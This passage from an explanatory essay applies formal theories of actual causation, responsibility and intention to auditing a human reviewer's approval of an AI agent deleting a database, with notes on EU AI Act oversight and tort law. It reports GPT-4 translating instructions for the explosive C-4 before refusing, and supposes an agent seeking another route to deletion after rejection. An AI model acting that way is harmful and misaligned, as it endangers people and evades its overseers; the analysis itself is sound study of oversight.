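An auditor usually can't tell why someone chose a model, but should be suspicious of a variable that no record supports. One of Halpern's proofs shows how to construct such variables. When the 2001 definition counts an event as a cause and the 2005 definition doesn't, adding variables can always make the 2001 verdict match the 2005 one. For each unwanted witness, Halpern adds a variable that is 1 only in the setting the witness relies on, and changes the outcome's equation so that the witness fails. He admits that the resulting model can be "unnatural", and that a natural alternative may not always exist. This is a fair way to prove a theorem, but in a dispute, an auditor should leave out a variable that only describes the situation an opponent needs, unless an engineer can find it in the system.

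A model may also include an option that nobody had, sometimes for a variable other than the candidate cause. In an example from Halpern, two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Under the two older definitions, the smaller polluter is a cause only if the larger one could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms. A lawyer could therefore implicate the smaller company by adding "dumps 50 kilograms" to the larger company's options, whether or not the larger company could have dumped that amount. The modified definition avoids this because the smaller company is tested only against the amount the larger one actually dumped. But a modeller can still add options to the candidate itself, such as "reject" for a prompt that had no reject button.

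A ranking written after the event is also suspect, because its author already knows which witness it must rule out. Halpern and Hitchcock point to legal standards that exist before any accident. We could judge a seat belt a cause of a death if it was weaker than the legal standard, but if it met the standard and still broke under extreme force, we would blame the circumstances of the crash. Contract terms and the conduct of a "reasonable person" can provide similar standards. For the 14:03 timer, a service contract from last year that tolerates some missed deadlines would be better evidence of what is normal than either lawyer's opinion.

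Gaps in a ranking are easier to miss. An unranked witness doesn't count, so a modeller can decide the case by declining to compare two situations. A gap doesn't prove bad faith, since Halpern's treatment of the antidote in the unpoisoned coffee relies on one. The auditor can fill the gap in each possible way and see whether the verdict changes. A gap can never make a single event a whole cause, but it can make the event part of one. In the rule-first model, leaving the rule's own witness unranked stops the rule from being a cause by itself. The rule and the approval then form a cause together, as long as the ranking still allows the situation where both are absent.

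Halpern and Hitchcock's earlier approach left no gaps, because it gave every situation a number, with higher numbers for less normal situations. In their example, a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to a patient forgets to treat him. They assign these ranks:

- **0:** no doctor is assigned and nobody treats him.
- **1:** one doctor is assigned and treats him.
- **2:** one doctor is assigned and nobody treats him.
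- **3:** one doctor is assigned and a different one treats him.

What actually happened, with no doctor treating the patient, has rank 2. Treatment by the assigned doctor has rank 1, so that doctor's failure to treat the patient is a cause of his staying ill. Treatment by any of the other 99 doctors has rank 3, so their failures aren't causes. An organisation could rank its reviewers in the same way, and an auditor could check the ranking against the duty rota.

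### When a specification fixes the variables

A modeller has much less freedom if somebody has already written down what the system is supposed to do. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (2009), in *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality*, applied the 2001 definition to such a case at IBM. Engineers there check hardware designs with a model checker, a program that tests whether a design satisfies a written formula. One formula forbids a new transaction from starting before the status of the last one has arrived. When a design fails, the model checker produces a counterexample, a step-by-step record of the signals that shows the failure. These records can be long and the formulas complicated, so Beer and colleagues built a tool that puts a red dot on each value that caused the formula to fail.

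The person using the tool has almost nothing to choose. Each variable is one signal at one step, its value is 0 or 1, and the formula determines whether the record passes. In one example, three signals should always be 1, but all are 0 at the start. Correcting only one signal wouldn't make the record pass, but each is still a cause under the 2001 definition, so the tool marks each with a dot. Under the modified definition, each would be part of a cause, like the approval in the plain model.

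Beer and colleagues also decided in advance how to handle repeated failures. Suppose a signal should always be 1 but is 0 at the third and fourth steps. Either 0 would break the formula by itself, but the tool analyses the record only up to the first failure, so it marks only the third step with a dot. They chose this rule because users usually care most about the first failure. A similar rule for deletions would count whatever first triggered the deletion as the cause, which in the database case is the approval. Since the rule applies to every record, nobody can adjust it to suit one case.

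Halpern cites the journal version, *Explaining counterexamples using causality* (Beer, Ben-David and Chockler, 2012), as an analysis of software errors in which the specification determines the variables. He adds that it isn't clear how anyone could automate an analysis that relied on adding variables without a principled way to choose them.

Even with the variables fixed, finding the exact causes is NP-complete. Beer and colleagues think trying every combination would often be feasible, because the records and formulas are usually short. But engineers use the tool interactively, so it runs a faster approximation whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the record and of the formula. In one of their examples, the approximation marks a value that isn't a cause. They say the dots matched users' intuitions in all their examples and saved a lot of time, but they support this with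 worked examples, not a controlled study of users.

The tool also doesn't find the fault in the design. It works only from the record, changing a signal there and evaluating the formula again without checking whether the hardware could have produced the edited record. For approvals, a similar tool could take a written policy, such as "no deletion without an approval in the previous ten minutes", and mark the log entries that broke it. This would be useful and hard to manipulate, but it would explain why the log broke the policy, not why the database was deleted. To explain the deletion, someone still has to model the dispatcher, the timer and the agent, and choose variables for them.

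### Fixing the model beforehand, and other safeguards

An organisation could still write down its causal model before anything goes wrong, when nobody yet knows which verdict they will want about a particular deletion. Medical researchers register their planned analyses before they see the results for much the same reason. When it installs an approval system, the organisation could publish the variables and their possible values, the order in which the software checks permissions, and the ranking it would use in a dispute.

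They might know which kind of verdict they wanted, though. An organisation that expects lawsuits could write a ranking under which its reviewers are never causes. Incidents also tend to involve something nobody thought to list, such as a script that retries failed deletions. It may be safer to commit to a rule for building models than to a single model. For example, the organisation could promise to include a variable for every branch of the permission code that can start an action, including any branch it discovers later.

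Another safeguard is to let an opponent propose a rival model. The owner's lawyer will want to point out a missing timer, and the reviewer's lawyer will want to point out a missing deny rule. But both need access to the code and the logs, and enough money to hire an engineer, which an individual reviewer may not have. The two sides may also leave out something that would embarrass them both, such as the fact that the reviewer and a manager both habitually approved requests in bulk.

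Finally, the auditor can report every reasonable analysis. Statisticians do this in a *multiverse analysis*, where they analyse the same data under many defensible combinations of choices and publish all the results. The table of sixteen verdicts is a small version. This approach stops people from reporting only the verdict they like, but someone still has to decide which analyses are reasonable, and the number grows quickly. Ten optional variables give 1,024 models, and with four rankings there are 4,096 verdicts. A list that long is hardly easier to use than a single verdict. The auditor would do better to discard the models that the logs or replays contradict, group those that differ only in harmless details, and state which choices separate the remaining groups.

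## Wording a control claim when acceptable models disagree

After an auditor discards the bad models of the 14:03 deletion, the plain model and the approval-first model remain, and they differ on whether the approval was a whole cause or only part of one. The auditor still has to write a sentence that a manager or judge can understand without knowing the models, and could choose among four wordings.

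| Wording | Evidence it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "The approval was a cause" | Logs and replays, plus a reason to prefer the approval-first model | The model, the definition and any ranking |
| "The approval was a cause relative to this model" | A witness that anyone can check | Whether the model fits the system |
| "The approval was a cause in every acceptable model considered" | A list of models, with a reason for each exclusion | Models that nobody thought of |
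| "A rejection would have stopped the deletion" | A replay with a rejection | What silence would have done, and what the reviewer understood |

Most people would read "the approval was a cause" as a plain fact. They couldn't tell from the sentence that the two lawyers agree about the log and disagree only about whether a timer failure counts as a possibility.

Adding "relative to this model" makes the claim safe but weak, because the claim is then only about the result of a calculation. It is also true that an approval causes an unrelated backup, relative to the model with the contrived variable N. The qualifier is useful only if the writer also states which tests the model has passed.

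The claim is false here if it says "in every acceptable model considered", because the approval is only part of a cause in the plain model. The auditor could change the claim to "at least part of a cause", which fits all six verdicts left at the end of the audit. But adding a model to the list can make such a sentence false and can never make it true, so anyone who wants it to be true has a reason to keep the list short. For example, the approval isn't even part of a cause in the model that treats the standing rule as background and has no variable for the timer, so the auditor has to explain why that model isn't on the list.

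### Whether a rejection would have worked

The sentence about rejection, [H ← reject](E = 0), concerns only the equations. It involves no frozen variables, minimality condition or ranking. An engineer can test it by rejecting the request on a copy of the system. Any accurate model that includes these values of H and E must yield the same result, so the plain and approval-first models agree once H has a value for rejection.

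A control claim still depends on which options and outcomes the auditor lists. A one-click rejection may work where one that needs a written explanation would come too late. "Stopped the action" could mean stopping the command on the reviewer's screen or saving the database. A rejection would stop the command, but it might not save the database if the agent looks for another way to delete it.

The sentence is also true of a reviewer who ignored the prompt, and of any colleague with a working "reject" button. It describes what a person could have done, so the auditor has to add what the reviewer did. A fuller version might read, "The reviewer approved the deletion at 14:03. A rejection would have stopped that command, but if the reviewer had not answered, it would have run at 14:05." Both lawyers could accept this version. It doesn't use the word "cause", which is unnecessary for many purposes.

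### Approving without reading

Now suppose there is no standing rule and the action runs only if the reviewer approves, so E = H. The reviewer clicks "approve" without reading the command, and the agent deletes a customer database. If we leave rankings aside, all four wordings are true, and the approval is a but-for cause. A spring that pressed the button after ten seconds would also have been a but-for cause, but nobody would say the spring controlled the agent.

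Unlike a spring, an attentive reviewer gives an answer that depends on the command. We could test this by changing the command and seeing whether the answer changes. Anthropic did this with its testers by swapping in a dangerous command, but a log of one click doesn't show what this reviewer would have done with a different command.

We might therefore say that a reviewer controls an action only if a different answer would have changed the action and a different action would have changed the answer. The deferring reviewer, who follows a risk score that is enough on its own to run the action, meets the second condition but not the first. The second condition may be too strict, because a saboteur who reads and approves every command seems to be in control even though no command would change the answer. What the reviewer knew when approving may matter more.

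### Conditions for responsibility

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, separates knowledge from causation. He is writing about decisions by AI systems, but his conditions can also be applied to a reviewer. An agent who performs an action is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

- **Control:** the agent had control over the action.
- **Causal:** the action caused the outcome.
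- **Epistemic:** the agent believed that some other action would have let them avoid being responsible for the outcome.

The epistemic condition mentions responsibility, which makes the definition circular, so Beckers replaces it with a comparison of probabilities. The agent must have had an alternative that they thought would make the outcome less likely. Failing that, they must have had one that left the outcome equally likely but was less likely to be a cause of it.

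"Control" here means control over one's own act, so a reviewer's control covers the click, not the deletion. Beckers assumes that an AI system has this control whenever its program runs correctly. A reviewer would lack it if a script had clicked the button. The choice of causal model affects this condition only through the list of things the reviewer could have done.

Whether the causal condition holds depends on the model. Beckers uses a definition close to his 2021 one, which requires a chain of necessary elements of sufficient sets from the action to the outcome, and some alternative action that would not have caused the outcome along the same path or part of it. By this test, the approval is a cause in both the plain and approval-first models, so those two no longer differ on it. But the approval still isn't a cause in the rule-first model, and the standing rule is a cause in the plain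 model but not in the approval-first one.

The epistemic condition depends on the model in two ways, as one of Beckers's examples shows. A bomb explodes if either of two switches is on. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that someone else will turn on the first switch, and turns on the second to make sure. In the model, the switches work through three detonators, one of which fires only when the first switch is on and the second is off. Leaving the second switch off can therefore be a cause of the explosion. The assassin's probability of causing the explosion is 40% with the second switch on and 60% with it off.

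If we remove the detonators from the model and say that either switch is enough, those figures become 100% and 0%. But in both models, turning on the switch raises the probability of an explosion from 60% to 100%. Beckers uses the example to argue that the probability of the outcome should come first. This probability also has the advantage that, like the sentence about rejection, it depends only on the equations, options and outcomes.

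He keeps the probability of causing the outcome as a second test because of cases like a ten-person firing squad. Each member believes the prisoner will die anyway, so without the second test nobody would be responsible. The same test applies to a reviewer who can't reject a deletion and knows that the standing rule will run it. Approving would cause the deletion and waiting would not, so the reviewer is responsible for approving. This seems right for someone who shoots a prisoner, but the reviewer could avoid responsibility by waiting two minutes, which wouldn't help the owner.

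Suppose the reviewer who approves prompts without reading them thinks that one in a thousand would destroy something important. Approving raises the reviewer's estimated probability of a loss from 0 to 0.001, which is enough to meet the epistemic condition. But Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which adds the increase in the probability of the outcome to a weighted increase in the probability of causing it. Both increases are 0.001 for this reviewer and 1 for someone who knows that the command will cause a loss, so the careless reviewer is a thousandth as responsible, whatever the weight.

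Beckers introduces the epistemic condition in terms of what the agent should have been able to foresee, but his formula uses what the agent actually believed. Under that formula, a reviewer can become less responsible by staying uninformed. An organisation would do better to use the probabilities that the reviewer would have assigned after reading the prompt.

### What the reviewer intended

A control claim may also suggest that the reviewer wanted the action to happen. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by asking what would make another choice just as good for the agent. In its example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. Bob intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car,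 because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

By this test, a reviewer who clicks "approve" just to clear the screen doesn't intend the deletion, because they would still click if the deletion were certain to happen anyway.

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's *subjective model*, the causal model that represents its beliefs. If every alternative led to the same outcome in a given situation, guaranteeing the outcome there would change nothing, and their minimality condition would remove that situation from the intention. So some alternative would have prevented the outcome. The proof doesn't freeze any variables, so the decision is also a but-for cause in the agent's model. An agent therefore can't intentionally cause an outcome that it believes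 will happen whatever it does.

But the reviewer and the investigator may have different models. Suppose the reviewer doesn't know about the standing rule and approves because they want the database gone. In the reviewer's model, E = H, so the approval is a but-for cause and the deletion is intentional. In the investigator's plain model, the approval is only part of a cause.

The reverse can also happen. Another reviewer believes that the rule will run the deletion whatever anyone does, and approves it to save two minutes. But a colleague removed the rule that morning, so the approval is a but-for cause in the investigator's model. The reviewer intended only to make the deletion happen sooner. An investigator therefore can't infer either intention or causation in the real system from the other. The code and logs are evidence for the investigator's model, while evidence for the reviewer's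 model would come from what the prompt displayed and what the reviewer had been told.

The models can even differ in how many things they contain. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Louis is driving to kill his uncle when he loses control of his car because he is nervous and runs over a pedestrian, who is his uncle. Louis's model represents the uncle and the pedestrian as two people when they are really one, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian. Similarly, a reviewer might approve deleting a database called "archive" without knowing that it holds the customer records.

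Ward and colleagues also propose inferring an agent's intentions by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent then acts differently. They tried this on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. It translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make C-4. Perhaps it didn't recognise what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case it had no such intention. Or perhaps it knew all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case the intention may have been real.

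The test assumes that the observer and the agent share a model, and so does replaying a prompt for a human reviewer. If the investigator adds "this will delete the customer records" and the reviewer now rejects the request, the new words may have changed what the reviewer believed. The new answer is then poor evidence of what the reviewer intended the first time.

### Oversight and liability in law

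Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which might not include an agent that manages databases. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override it, and stop it. The article does not require them to have caused any particular outcome.

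This standard is close to "a rejection would have stopped the action", but it also requires understanding. If the 14:03 prompt had only an "approve" button, and the reviewer had no other way to stop the deletion, the arrangement would probably fail the standard. The approval would still be a cause in the approval-first model.

The article comes closest to requiring approval in its rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Users of such a system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with an exception for some policing and border uses. Each confirmation would be a but-for cause of the action even if both people clicked without looking, but clicking without looking would not meet the requirement to verify separately. Organisations using any high-risk system must assign oversight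 to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

Tort law focuses more on what caused the harm. A draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American law, uses the but-for test but makes an exception for harm with several sufficient causes. *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024), a Massachusetts jury instruction, explains the exception with two careless campers whose fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed the lodge, and each camper's negligence counts as a factual cause. This example has the same structure as the plain model, where the modified definition would make each camper's negligence only part of a cause.

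The exception applies only when both causes are operating at the time of the harm. It fits a dispatcher that finds an approval and a rule together, but it may not fit a rule whose timer still had two minutes to run. Without the exception, the jury would apply the ordinary test, and the reviewer's lawyer could argue that the deletion would have happened anyway. The two-minute gap makes the approval a whole cause in the approval-first model, but it could weaken the owner's case in court unless the court treats the harm as the loss at 14:03.

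The standing rule may also have been reasonable, so that only the approval was careless. The classic case on this point is *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920), which Kohn (2022) discusses in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*. Sparks from a railway engine started a fire that joined another of unknown origin, and the court treated the railway as a cause of the damage, although the other fire would have been enough. Kohn reports that by 2022 the American Law Institute was debating whether to bar compensation when the other cause was innocent. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, describes a later draft that took no position on damages in such cases.

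The Massachusetts instruction also normally requires the negligence, rather than the approval, to have been necessary for the harm. If the reviewer's negligence was failing to read the command, the owner has to show that a reviewer who read it would probably have rejected it. If a careful reviewer would also have approved it, the negligence did not cause the harm, even at a single gate where the approval was a but-for cause.

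Some of these difficulties may disappear if the owner sues the organisation instead of the reviewer. The organisation adopted the rule, and a court may also hold it responsible for its employee's click. If there had been neither rule nor click, the deletion would not have run, so the organisation's conduct as a whole passes the but-for test in both the plain and approval-first models.
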